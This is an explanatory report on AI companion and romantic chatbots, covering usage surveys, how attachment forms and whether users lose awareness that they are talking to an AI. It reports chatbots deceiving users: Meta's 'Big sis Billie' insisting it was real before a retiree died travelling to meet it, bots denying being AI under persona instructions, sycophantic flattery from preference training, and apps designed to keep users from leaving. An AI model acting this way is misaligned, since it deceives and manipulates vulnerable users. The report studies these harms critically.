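# AI companions, romantic and sexual chatbots, and whether users lose sight of talking to an AI

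## What are AI companions, and who uses them?

AI companions are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance, sexual conversation or emotional support. Some companies build chatbots specifically for these uses. Others sell general assistants for office work, homework and looking things up, and some customers confide in those assistants too. Researchers disagree about whether attachment to a chatbot comforts people or isolates them, and about whether users stay aware that they are talking to an AI. The subject drew wide public attention after families sued AI companies over the deaths of young users.

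### Kinds of companion

A companion app is built and sold for companionship. The best known is Replika, where each user typically has one companion, gives it a name and a face, and may talk to it for years. On Character.AI and CHAI, anyone can write a short description of a character, such as a film villain or a jealous boyfriend, and publish it for others to talk to. Much of this use is storytelling. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, excluded 41 of the 155 transcripts that adult users of Replika and Character.AI had donated to an earlier study because they contained only roleplay, in which user and chatbot act out a story. Common Sense Media, a US non-profit focused on children and media, noted in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* (2025) that companies may present such products as friends, confidants or even therapists, and that Character.AI was marketing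 to children as young as 13.

Sexual chat services sell erotic roleplay, often with generated pictures. Animated avatars add a moving, speaking figure. In 2025, for example, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, gave its Grok assistant a flirtatious cartoon character called Ani. These categories overlap. *Mapping the Parasocial AI Market* (Qian, Izumikawa and colleagues, 2025) counted 110 companion platforms, some offering care and others "mating-oriented" companionship, but concluded that most one-sided bonds with AI form with general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT.

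Those bonds often begin by accident. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, compare this to how friendships form at work. Someone asks an AI assistant for help with a tense email, vents about the colleague who will receive it, and gets a sympathetic answer. The next conversation may be only about the person's feelings.

### What the user sees and what runs underneath

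Suppose a woman opens a companion app and tells Marco, an AI companion she set up in the spring, that her job interview went badly. Within seconds, a reply appears beside a portrait of a man in a chef's jacket: "I've been thinking about you since Tuesday. Was it the salary question again?"

When a user sent a message to Marco, her AI companion, the app assembled a long text that she never saw. It began with a persona, a few paragraphs saying that Marco is 34, cooks in Lisbon and likes to tease. Next came stored memories, short notes such as "interview on Thursday, nervous about salary", and then her recent messages, ending with the new one. The app sent all this to a language model, a program that has learned from enormous quantities of writing how to continue a text, and the model generated what a man like Marco might write next. Between her messages, no process was running on her behalf.

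A chatbot's memory can be quite simple. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) gave a research chatbot memory by having a second model summarise each conversation. The summary listed facts about the user, their preferences and emotions, earlier advice, and anything the chatbot had claimed about its identity. The researchers then added these summaries to the hidden text at the start of the next session.

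General-purpose assistants are built from much the same parts as AI companions, but the company gives them a blander persona, which users can change. In Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey of 1,000 Americans who use chatbots for personal purposes, 19% had named their chatbot and 16% had customised its personality.

### From ELIZA to present assistants

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published an account of ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its most famous script imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA searched each sentence for keywords and put the user's words into a ready-made reply. For example, it answered "my boyfriend made me come here" with "your boyfriend made you come here".

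Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. Her request is a classic case of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities such as feelings or intentions to something that is not human. People can anthropomorphize a thing without being mistaken about what it is, as when they plead with a car that won't start, and the secretary knew that ELIZA was a program.

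Scripted programs were narrow and repetitive, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that users could easily detect their limits. Replika came out in 2017. Its founder, Eugenia Kuyda, had earlier built a chatbot from the text messages of a friend who had died. Large language models then made long, open-ended conversations possible. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, opened Character.AI to the public in 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

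Since then, general-purpose assistants have come to behave more like companions. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour, which invites a bond, such as expressing warmth or claiming to have feelings. Scores rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale, though another AI model did the scoring.

### How many people use them

Published estimates of AI companion use run from 4% to more than 70%. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center. It first asked whether they ever used "an artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot". About half did, and only they were asked about particular uses. Elon University worked with the polling firm YouGov, which screened 4,031 adult internet users for seven personal uses of AI. The British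 figures come from Kirk and colleagues, who questioned 2,028 adults before a four-week trial of chatbot conversations. They recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and matched the sample to the census on age, gender and race.

Three surveys cover younger people. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) draws on a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 US teenagers. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025) is the source of the highest figure in circulation. Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital conducted the survey with the widest reach, which Gault (2026) reported on in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*.

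| Source | People asked | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Ever using a chatbot "for companionship" | 4% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | The same adults | Ever using one "for emotional support or advice" | 10% |
| Elon University | 4,031 US adult internet users, May 2026 | Any of seven personal uses in the past six months, including entertainment | 27% |
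| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults, April to June 2025 | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% |
| Pew Research Center | 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17, autumn 2025 | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
| Pew Research Center | The same teenagers | Casual conversation | 16% |
| Gault, on Gallup's study | More than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries | Using AI as a companion | 33% |
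| Common Sense Media | US teenagers aged 13 to 17 | Using an AI companion at least once | 72% |

Most of the spread comes from what each organisation counted. Of the people in Elon University's 27%, two-thirds had used a chatbot to entertain themselves, but only 20% had used one for companionship when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. That 20% is about 5% of all adult internet users, which is close to the 4% that Gottfried and colleagues found with a similar question.

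Common Sense Media's 72% also includes teenagers who tried a companion only once. Just over half of teenagers used companions at least a few times a month. About a third had used them for social interaction or relationships, a category that includes roleplay and conversation practice. The British figure of 33% covers anyone who had used AI for these purposes in the past year, while 8% did so weekly and 4% daily.

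The percentages also depend on who or what is counted. The 4% and 10% of all US adults become 8% and 20% when Gottfried and colleagues count only chatbot users. Shi and colleagues cite another US survey in which around 25% of users had turned to AI for emotional support. They also cite company reports in which emotional support made up about 3% of all interactions with ChatGPT and Claude. Because the 3% is a share of interactions, someone who asks forty questions about spreadsheets and one seeking support over a divorce barely affects it, but counts fully in a survey of people.

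Age and country explain some of the remaining gap. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) reports that 7% of Americans under 30 use chatbots for companionship and 20% for emotional support, compared with 1% and 2% of those aged 65 and over. Gallup's sample includes countries where young people use AI far more than Americans do. Gault reports that almost 40% of young Brazilians use it daily, compared with 20% in the United States, Canada and Britain. Almost half of young Australians with an AI companion rated the relationship highly, compared with 12% in Poland.

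All of these surveys have some bias. The 4% may be a little low because a person who uses only Replika might answer no to a question about chatbots "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot" and then never be asked about companionship. The British 33% may be high because people who do paid studies online are probably more comfortable with chatbots than the average adult, and Kirk and colleagues found that heavy AI users were 11 times as likely as others to have sought companionship or support from AI. The best supported estimate is that about 4 or 5% of US adults have deliberately used AI for companionship, and about twice as many for emotional support.

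Dedicated companion products account for a small part of this use. Kirk and colleagues report that 5% used AI made for companionship and 68% used general-purpose AI. According to a chart caption in the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on the same survey, these are percentages of participants who reported any companionship use, not of all 2,028 adults. Participants could name several products. If that group is roughly 33% of the sample, fewer than 2% of all participants had used a dedicated companion. In the United States, Gottfried and colleagues similarly found that 44% of adults use ChatGPT and 3% use Character.AI. Research on Replika users, which shaped early ideas about who seeks out an AI companion, therefore describes a minority of the people now doing so.

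### Reliance, dependence and cause

Many people who use AI for personal matters do not consider it a companion. In Elon University's survey, 53% said their chatbot was not a friend, 31% said it was, and 15% said the relationship was more complicated. One respondent called AI "my only real buddy that won't betray me", and another compared it to a calculator.

Nguyen and colleagues define emotional reliance as turning to an AI for emotional support and help managing one's emotions. They do not treat it as harmful in itself. A man who talks through a bad day with a chatbot and then goes to dinner with friends relies on it in this sense. Reliance becomes emotional dependence, which they call overreliance, when it is compulsive or exclusive, or when it erodes the person's autonomy. Hours of use alone do not distinguish dependence from reliance. The same man would be dependent if he could not stop,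 cancelled the dinner to keep chatting, and let the chatbot decide whether he should see those friends again.

In Gallup's study, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but this correlation does not show that the chatbot caused it. There are at least three possible explanations. Lonely people may turn to chatbots for company, time with a chatbot may crowd out friends and make people lonelier, or something else, such as a move to a new town, may cause both the loneliness and the chatting. Gault reports that Gallup's researchers said they could not tell such explanations apart from their findings. The same problem affects any link between heavy use and distress. Asking people twice, some months apart, helps to show which came first, but worsening depression could still cause both later distress and later use.

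A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people to conditions at random. Researchers might have half the participants talk to a warm chatbot for a month and the other half to a formal one. With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average in loneliness, age, temperament and everything else, including things nobody measured. If one group ends the month lonelier, the researchers can attribute the difference to the chatbot's manner.

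Volunteers in a trial who chat for ten minutes a day because the study requires it may respond differently from people who chose a companion and talk to it for hours at night. Trials also seldom last more than a few weeks, and no ethics board would let researchers push participants towards a crisis. Evidence about the rarest and most serious harms therefore comes mainly from court filings, clinical reports and chat logs. These can show in detail what happened to one person, but not how often it happens, and a court filing gives only one side's account.

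## How does a chatbot come to feel like a friend or partner?

Attachment to a chatbot begins with habits people have from talking to each other. They thank it, apologise to it and answer its questions, often while insisting that it is only a program. The chatbot's design and training then encourage further attachment.

### Automatic social responses

In the 1990s Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, and his colleagues ran experiments with ordinary desktop computers. In one, people completed a session with a computer and then rated its performance. They gave it higher marks when the same computer asked for the rating than when they answered on a second computer or on paper, much as people are kinder about a teacher to the teacher's face. People also applied gender stereotypes to computers and favoured machines on their own team. Nass and Moon (2000) reviewed this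 work in *Machines and Mindlessness* and concluded that people apply social rules to computers without thinking about it.

*The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) reports that these effects appeared even in people who explicitly denied that computers warranted social treatment. Nass and Moon therefore did not think that their participants held false beliefs about computers. According to *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026), they used "anthropomorphism" only for a deliberate belief that a machine has human characteristics, which is narrower than the usual meaning, and treated the automatic response as separate.

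The original finding that people treat computers socially may no longer hold for desktop computers. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the classic test and did not find the effect. A preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, still found it in older adults, particularly those aged 43 to 51, but not in adults aged 18 to 29. Perhaps desktop computers have become too familiar. Chatbots give people much more to respond to, and *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) argues that researchers should now ask which features make a computer a social actor again. The early experiments also used simple machines in single sessions, so they cannot explain how a bond grows over weeks.

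### Closeness through self-disclosure

Social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor developed to explain human relationships, is one account of how a user grows close to a chatbot. In the theory, one person reveals something slightly private, the other accepts it and reveals something in return, and both share something a little more private next time.

Confiding in a chatbot carries little of the risk of confiding in a person. Lin and Hou (2026), in *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students*, interviewed seven students who used ChatGPT and were in romantic relationships. One said, "I would tell ChatGPT things I would never tell him." Another liked not having to worry about hurting its feelings. All seven recognised its limits, and one called it "still just a machine".

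A chatbot can invent a private life to share with its user. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of such invented disclosures on 492 university students. Each student spent about 15 minutes exchanging answers to set questions with an unseen partner. Some pairs made small talk, while others discussed subjects such as their most treasured memory. The partner's answers came either from real students or from PaLM 2, a Google language model that the researchers had asked to write as six fictional students.

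Among participants who believed that their partner was human, those who discussed the deeper questions felt closer to the AI's characters than to the real students, with average ratings of 4.48 and 3.85. Small talk produced no reliable difference. The AI's answers contained more words about the self, emotions and social life, and participants felt closer and disclosed slightly more to partners who used more of these words. How much participants disclosed did not reliably predict how close they felt, so the experiment supports only part of the theory.

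The researchers had collected all the answers beforehand, so no partner was reacting to what a participant had just written, and personal-sounding text was enough to create closeness. Among people told they were talking to an AI, closeness still rose by about one point during the conversation, although it ended lower than among people who believed they had a human partner (3.72 against 4.17). The comparison of deep answers rests on only six fictional and six real partners, and the study excluded students with mental health problems, who may respond differently.

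### What the product adds

A persona gives the user someone in particular to talk to. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a chatbot named Day and asked 22 adults to talk to it over several weeks. They gave it hidden instructions to keep a consistent character, write casually and present itself as human, although the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot. When one woman asked how an AI could eat pizza, Day denied being an AI. The same woman started using exclamation marks because Day did.

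Memory makes the persona seem attentive over time. Thirteen of the 22 participants grew more confident and forthcoming when Day remembered details about them. One enjoyed picking up where she had left off, as if debriefing someone after work. Another found Day's memory unsettling, because "no friend is gonna remember and retain as much".

AI companions are also available when people are not. Shi and colleagues note that friends and therapists may be asleep or busy late at night or just after a quarrel, and that even a friend who is available may judge or feel burdened. Over time, someone used to instant replies may find human company slow and unreliable by comparison.

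Voice is another human cue. Reeves and Nass found in the 1990s that people assigned a gender even to synthetic voices. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) suggests that expressive voices may increase engagement and strengthen bonds, but the study did not test this. There is less evidence for the effect of voice than for that of the other features.

Many chatbots claim feelings, and such relationship-seeking behaviour has grown more common in recent models. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues, collects examples from chat logs and interviews. ChatGPT told one user that it wished it could "reach through this screen" and hug them. Other chatbots claimed to blush, or thanked users for their trust after ordinary remarks, which made small talk seem like a confession. Such claims can affect even people who doubt them. One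 user of the chatbot Day felt she had hurt its feelings and needed to make up for it. The claims can also backfire. Five of the 22 users objected when Day described physical activities such as making coffee.

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter the user. A woman in Hiniker and colleagues' research told her AI boyfriend that she gave up on things easily. The chatbot replied that giving up meant "taking responsibility for yourself", and she came to see the habit as a strength. *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) cites evidence that compliments from a computer can work about as well as those from a person.

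### How training rewards warmth and flattery

A company can make a chatbot flattering without intending to. After a language model has learned to continue text, developers usually train it further on people's preferences. A rater sees two replies to the same message and picks the one they prefer. A second model learns from many such choices to score replies, and further training makes the chatbot more likely to give high-scoring ones.

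Suppose a user writes that a friend has stopped returning her calls. Reply A says that she has been a loyal friend and deserves better. Reply B asks whether anything happened between them. Reply A is nicer to read, and 60% of raters choose it. A standard formula relates that share to the two scores, *r*:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If raters prefer reply A to reply B 60% of the time, A's score is about 0.41 higher. In the usual mathematical description, training then multiplies the odds of the model writing A rather than B by e^(0.41/β), where β controls how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. If β is 0.1, the odds grow almost 58-fold, so a model that began by writing each reply equally often would end up writing A about 98% of the time. Real training has other goals and rarely runs to this limit, but the example shows how a mild preference among raters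 can become a near-constant habit in the chatbot.

The raters in this example judged reasonably, but each judged only one reply, and none saw how two months of such replies affected the friendship. In 2025, OpenAI had a related problem with an update that made ChatGPT conspicuously flattering, and withdrew it. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened other signals that limited sycophancy.

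Shi and colleagues put more of the blame on business incentives. Companies benefit when users talk longer and come back, which also gives them a reason to make chatbots agreeable, and some deliberately design companion apps to stop users from leaving. Ratings and commercial pressure can both make a chatbot warmer, so its warmth alone doesn't show what its makers intended.

### Seeking a companion, or drifting into one

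Some people install an app such as Replika expecting a relationship from the start. Hwang and colleagues describe the theory of psychologist Nicholas Epley and his co-authors that people anthropomorphise more when human qualities come readily to mind, when they need to interact effectively with something, and when they lack connection with others. A lonely person designing a partner with a human face may well meet all three conditions.

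Other people start with a practical task. Shi and colleagues cite an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, which suggested that many members had not been looking for one. One woman in Hiniker and colleagues' study used Claude for everyday tasks. It wrote an essay for her and added an acknowledgement to "my human romantic partner". She took this as a confession, asked Claude about their relationship, and began a romance with it.

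People who drift in this way may not describe themselves as companion users. Lin and Hou cite a study in which 92.9% of students showed companionship-style behaviour in their chat logs, but only 11.8% said they used AI for companionship. The size of that gap depends on how companionship-style behaviour is defined, but it suggests that surveys asking about "companionship" could miss a good deal of emotional use.

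In an invented example, Hannah asks a general-purpose assistant to soften an email to Tom, a colleague who took credit for her work. The assistant rewrites it and adds that it must have been infuriating after all the hours she put in. She thanks the assistant without thinking about why.

A week later she asks for help with a meeting agenda. The assistant has stored a note about the email and asks how things went with Tom. She tells it about the argument that followed, then says she has not been sleeping. It says it is glad she trusted it with this.

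In the third week, Hannah opens the app at one in the morning without a task. Her husband is asleep, and she would have to explain the whole story to him anyway. The assistant says that Tom is probably jealous of her, which she finds comforting but can't check. By the sixth week, when her sister calls to ask how work is going, Hannah says it is fine because she has already talked about it with the assistant that day.

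Shi and colleagues call this process path dependence. Each good experience raises a person's opinion of AI as a source of support, which makes them more likely to choose it next time. Their main evidence is a study with OpenAI in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers assigned each participant to personal, open-ended or non-personal topics, and asked them before and after the study whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI.

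| Assigned topic | Preference for AI | Preference for humans |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Up 11.6% | Down 10.3% |
| Open-ended | Up 9.5% | Down 5.4% |
| Non-personal | Little change | Little change |

The open-ended group is the most relevant to Hannah, because nobody told its members to discuss their problems. Their preferences still moved towards AI. However, the study measured what people said they would prefer, and someone who reports a slightly greater preference for AI may still call their sister as often as before.

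### How the bond develops over a month

Hwang and colleagues tried to observe people forming a bond with a new chatbot. They first surveyed 303 American adults who used Replika or Character.AI. The survey's 22 measures covered how users saw the companion, how they interacted with it and how attached they were. Three stood out when the researchers considered them all together: agency, the impression that the companion could think, plan and act; parasocial interaction, a sense of friendship with a figure who cannot fully return it; and engagement, active involvement in the conversation.

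The researchers proposed that perceived agency encourages a sense of friendship, friendship encourages engagement, and engagement leads to attachment. The survey results fit this account, but the order is uncertain. The survey measured everything at once, and when the researchers swapped friendship and engagement in their wider set of models, about half of the links remained statistically significant. Whether users shared positive or negative things did not explain attachment, which suggests that continuing to talk may matter more than confiding troubles.

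For the second part, 110 of these users talked once a week to a plain chatbot called Study Bot. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, kept a record of earlier sessions and had brief instructions to listen as an AI companion. It had no face and no name other than Study Bot. Participants rated it each week on the same measures. In the first week, their ratings were already close to those they had given their own companions. The gap widened in the second week and narrowed in the third and fourth.

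In week-by-week comparisons, ratings of the two chatbots differed significantly on eight measures in the first week and on nine in the fourth. Hwang and colleagues report that 16 of the 22 measures "converged" within the month, but much of that convergence was a recovery from the second-week dip. Participants also still saw their own companion as much harder to replace and expected to miss it more.

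People who already had a companion probably carried their expectations over to Study Bot, since their earlier ratings predicted how they rated it. Only 84 participants remained in the fourth week, and the less engaged were more likely to leave. The study shows that experienced users can quickly treat a plain chatbot much like a companion, but it included no newcomers, so it can't show how fast they would form a bond.

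Half of the 22 participants Yun and colleagues interviewed said that Day sometimes seemed to have its own agenda, mostly because of how it asked questions. In one mode it kept asking about the same subject, and in the other it said it was bored and changed the topic. One woman felt "pushed" and wanted time to catch her breath. Another liked being interrupted when she was dwelling on a problem, and said that Day had "a mind of its own".

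Before a session, a second language model read the person's chat history and wrote goals for Day, such as exploring the roots of one participant's guilt. The researchers revealed these goals to participants at the end of the study. One participant concluded that Day had been "the mastermind of our conversation", while another compared it to a vacuum cleaner, which people can use without knowing how it works. Even after reading the goals, participants still said that Day had "wanted depth" or "decided to move on".

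## Do users forget that they are talking to an AI?

When a researcher asks, people who have an AI companion nearly always know that it is an AI. But someone who knows this may still lose sight of it partway through a conversation, or believe that the AI loves them. "Forgetting" can refer to at least four different states, and evidence about one often has little bearing on the others.

| State | What the user believes | What would show it |
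|---|---|---|
| False belief | A human is writing the messages | The user names a human when asked who is writing, or acts accordingly, for example by travelling to meet them |
| Immersion | It is an AI, but the user is not thinking about that | The user answers correctly when asked, yet is startled when something in the chat brings the fact back |
| Belief in feelings | It is an AI, and it is conscious or has emotions | The user says so in answer to a direct question, outside the conversation and outside any story |
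| Delusion | Something plainly untrue, such as that the AI has entered the physical world | The belief survives clear evidence against it, and a clinician has ruled out roleplay, religious belief and other explanations |

Loss of awareness is a general term for states in which a user's beliefs, feelings or actions no longer reflect the fact that the companion is an AI. A user who writes "I know you missed me today" may think that a woman in another city is reading it, may be absorbed in the conversation, or may believe that software can miss people. The user may also just be acting out a story. Chat logs alone are therefore rarely enough to tell which state someone was in.

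### Believing that a human is there

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef from New Jersey, died in March 2025 after setting out to meet "Big sis Billie", a female chatbot persona created by Meta, Facebook's owner. Horwitz (2025) reconstructed the case for Reuters in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, using the chat transcript and interviews with the family. Wongbandue had suffered a stroke in 2017, had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood and was waiting for a dementia screening. He had started exchanging messages with the chatbot on Facebook Messenger, where he kept in touch with friends in Thailand.

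The conversation was about a thousand words long. Wongbandue at first addressed Billie as a sister, but the chatbot flirted with him, said it had feelings for him and suggested they meet. He asked repeatedly whether it was real. It replied, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" and later gave him a New York address and a door code. His wife and daughter could not talk him out of the trip. He was hurrying to catch a train in the dark when he fell near a car park and injured his head and neck. He died after three days on life support.

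The screen carried signs that Billie was an AI. The chat opened with a notice that AI generated the messages, but Billie's first few texts pushed it out of view. The letters "AI" appeared in small type under Billie's name, but the picture had a blue tick beside it, which Meta uses to mark a profile as authentic. Horwitz also saw Meta's internal rules for its chatbots, which ran to more than 200 pages, and found no restriction on chatbots claiming to be real people. Four months after the death, Billie and other Meta personas were still telling a Reuters reporter that they were real people.

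Wongbandue's daughter believes that he would probably have stayed at home if the chatbot had not claimed to be real. Nobody can test that, and Meta declined to comment on his death. His confusion also makes him unlike most users. But he had doubts and asked the chatbot whether it was real, so the case is as much about its false answer as about his failing memory. It shows that a user can come to believe a chatbot is a real person on a mainstream service, even with an AI label on the screen, but not how often this happens.

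### Can people tell a chatbot from a human?

Healthy adults also do badly when they have only the text to go on. The usual experiment is the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge exchanges messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine, then decides which is which. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), judges had five minutes to chat with both at once. They took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when the researchers instructed it to adopt a humanlike persona, and 36% of the time without the persona. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones says that a model with the right instructions can match people's tone, directness, humour and fallibility.

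*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) points out that a perfect imitation should score 50%, because judges could only guess. The score was 73%, so the judges must have noticed some difference between their two partners and misread it. Perhaps they expected a machine to be stiff and formal, which the persona was not.

An online game called "Human or Not?" ran a simpler version with more than 1.5 million players. Each chatted with one partner for two minutes and then guessed whether it was a human or a bot. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports that players were right 68% of the time overall but only 60% of the time when the partner was a bot. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* objects that the game was a very simple test at which people do poorly anyway. That criticism is fair if the aim is to measure machine intelligence, but it matters less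 here because someone casually answering messages isn't rigorously testing their partner either.

Knowing a person well may not help much in telling them apart from a chatbot. Wellyanto and colleagues built a chatbot that imitated one member of their team, using ten years of that person's messages. Friends and colleagues then spent up to ten minutes in a chat room with the real person and the imitation, discussing a set problem such as how to rescue a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. They picked the real person in 13 of 20 rounds. With so few rounds, that result is compatible with pure guessing and also with being right about four times in five. The rules also forbade personal questions unrelated to the topic, which a suspicious friend would normally ask.

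People also have trouble recognizing AI-generated speech. *RealityTest* (2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, cites an experiment in which listeners correctly identified it only about 60% of the time.

Unlike these judges, someone who opens Replika has the app's name, its advertising and the memory of designing the character as evidence that it is an AI. This probably explains why confusion seems to arise mostly outside companion apps. *RealityTest* surveyed 503 British adults, and 63% recalled being unsure at some point whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. About 90% of the situations they described involved customer service. The researchers added reports from Reddit, and only seven of the 356 they could classify concerned AI companions or AI therapy.

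Even so, their Reddit sample includes four discussions in which Character.AI users, who had gone to the site to talk to AI characters, began to suspect that real people were writing the replies and asked whether this was so. The researchers found the discussions by searching for phrases such as "am I talking to a bot", so the number doesn't show how common the suspicion is.

### What chatbots answer when users ask

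A user who can't tell from the writing or the voice can ask. In *RealityTest*, 784 people from 49 countries read or heard the end of an imagined conversation, then gave the next thing they would say to find out whether their partner was an AI. Only 31% of the responses were direct questions about whether the partner was an AI. Some were questions about the partner's life ("Are you married?") or requests for a video call, and 37% were not clearly attempts to find out. Direct questions were less common in the dating scenarios, probably because they risk offending a real person.

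A chatbot's reply when asked directly whether it is an AI depends heavily on instructions that the user never sees. *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) asked six text models 20 versions of this question. One set of instructions gave the model the role of a 20-year-old woman called Jane and did not mention hiding anything. *RealityTest* later tested 17 text models in roles such as an AI companion or a bank's customer service agent. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, tried five questions and challenges on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 20 times each. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) tested 16 models that anyone can download.

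| Source | Instructions to the chatbot | Replies that acknowledged being an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gausen and colleagues | Be a helpful assistant | Almost 100% in most models |
| Gausen and colleagues | Be Jane, aged 20 | Under 50% in most models |
| Gausen and colleagues | Be Jane, and do not say you are an AI | Under 1.5% in every model |
| *RealityTest* | Play a role | 8% to 92%, depending on the model |
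| *RealityTest* | Never say you are an AI | 3% to 27% among the six best performers |
| *Love, Lies, and Language Models* | Keep up a human persona | 0% |
| *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* | Be a professional, such as a neurosurgeon | 36% on average |

The last row is not quite comparable with the others. Its questions were about the chatbot's knowledge and expertise, so a model could fail just by not mentioning that it was an AI. In the other studies, users asked directly whether they were talking to an AI. Some replies dodged the question, and others were lies, such as "No, I'm Marcus—just a regular guy."

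Training seems to greatly affect whether a chatbot admits to being an AI. In *RealityTest*, OpenAI's GPT-4o did so in 13% of replies, while its newer GPT-5.1 did so in 86%. But Claude Opus 4.6, which disclosed that it was an AI nearly 90% of the time when it had no role to play, did so less than 5% of the time after a one-sentence instruction to conceal it. The wording of the user's question explained more of the variation between text replies (26%) than the choice of model did (18%). Someone who gets a false answer might therefore get a true one by rephrasing the question, though few people would think to try.

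Gausen and colleagues propose that every model should answer truthfully when a user directly asks whether it is human. A chatbot could still answer questions about its role, such as "Are you my girlfriend?", in character, because a user and an AI can agree to that description, but "Are you a human?" has only one true answer. People who enjoy the fiction could keep it going as long as they liked. The researchers accept that the rule would not help people who never think to ask. It would have applied to Wongbandue, who asked more than once.

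### Knowing and loving at once

Most research on attachment to AI companions involves people who know they are talking to an AI. In 2023, after the companion app Soulmate announced that it was closing, Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, asked its users open-ended questions about the loss. She received answers from 58 of them in the days around the shutdown. One user, whom she calls Mike, told Banks that losing his companion, Anne, felt "like I'm losing the love of my life."

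Banks explains in Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* that the people she heard from understood that the chatbot was not a real person. She sums up their attitude as "even if it's not real, my feelings about the connection are". Syracuse University reports that a few users were merely disappointed rather than grieving, while others were deeply distraught.

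This is good evidence that Soulmate's users did not think a human was writing to them, but it is less informative about the other states. In the published study, Banks found that most users described the loss as a metaphorical or literal death. Someone who calls it a literal death knows that no human typist has died, but may still believe that somebody has. A shutdown notice also forces people to think of their companion as software that a company can switch off, so their answers that week cannot show how much they thought of it that way on an ordinary day.

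*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) provides better evidence of immersion, from interviews with 16 young adults who had a current or past AI partner. A 24-year-old man in a relationship with ChatGPT disliked it when his companion mentioned being an AI. He said it felt "really bad to suddenly realize" partway through a chat what he was talking to. He had chosen ChatGPT himself and had known all along that it was an AI, so he could only "realize" it if he had stopped thinking about it.

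Another man of the same age, who used an app called CrushOn AI, said that when he felt low or depressed, he would "start thinking that he's a real person and that he can help me", but added that this was not true. If other users are like him, they may be least aware that they are talking to an AI when they most need to judge what it tells them. But this rests on one man's recollection, and nobody observed him at the time.

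Readers and filmgoers seek out immersion, and Gausen and colleagues treat it as a legitimate thing for users to want. Yun and colleagues, who built the chatbot Day, argue that people can know an AI is engineered and still engage with it as a humanlike companion. They recommend that chatbots explain how they work when asked, so that users can safely suspend disbelief. Their own study suggests this could be difficult, since seeing Day's hidden goals made some participants feel empowered but spoiled the experience for others.

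### Believing that the companion has feelings

A person can know that a companion is software and still think it is conscious. Yun and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which one in five US adults believed that some AI systems were already sentient. That is several times the share who use chatbots for companionship, so many people hold this belief without having a companion. Using a companion may strengthen the belief. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a relationship-seeking AI raised belief in AI consciousness by about 5 points.

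Chen and Hiniker's participants were often undecided about this. A 20-year-old woman whose AI partner played a professor kept wondering whether he was "just being programmed and designed to do so" or genuinely liked her. After each update, she wondered whether he was still the same person. An 18-year-old man showed no such concern and said he never really asked his companion how she felt.

Knowing how a chatbot works does not necessarily weaken a user's romantic attachment to it. A 23-year-old woman had a companion on Claude that once promised to love her forever. After a change in the safety rules, the companion began to refuse intimate conversation, and she accused it of breaking its promise. It answered that the company could adjust its parameters at any time. She understood the explanation but kept arguing with the companion about whether it had been dishonest.

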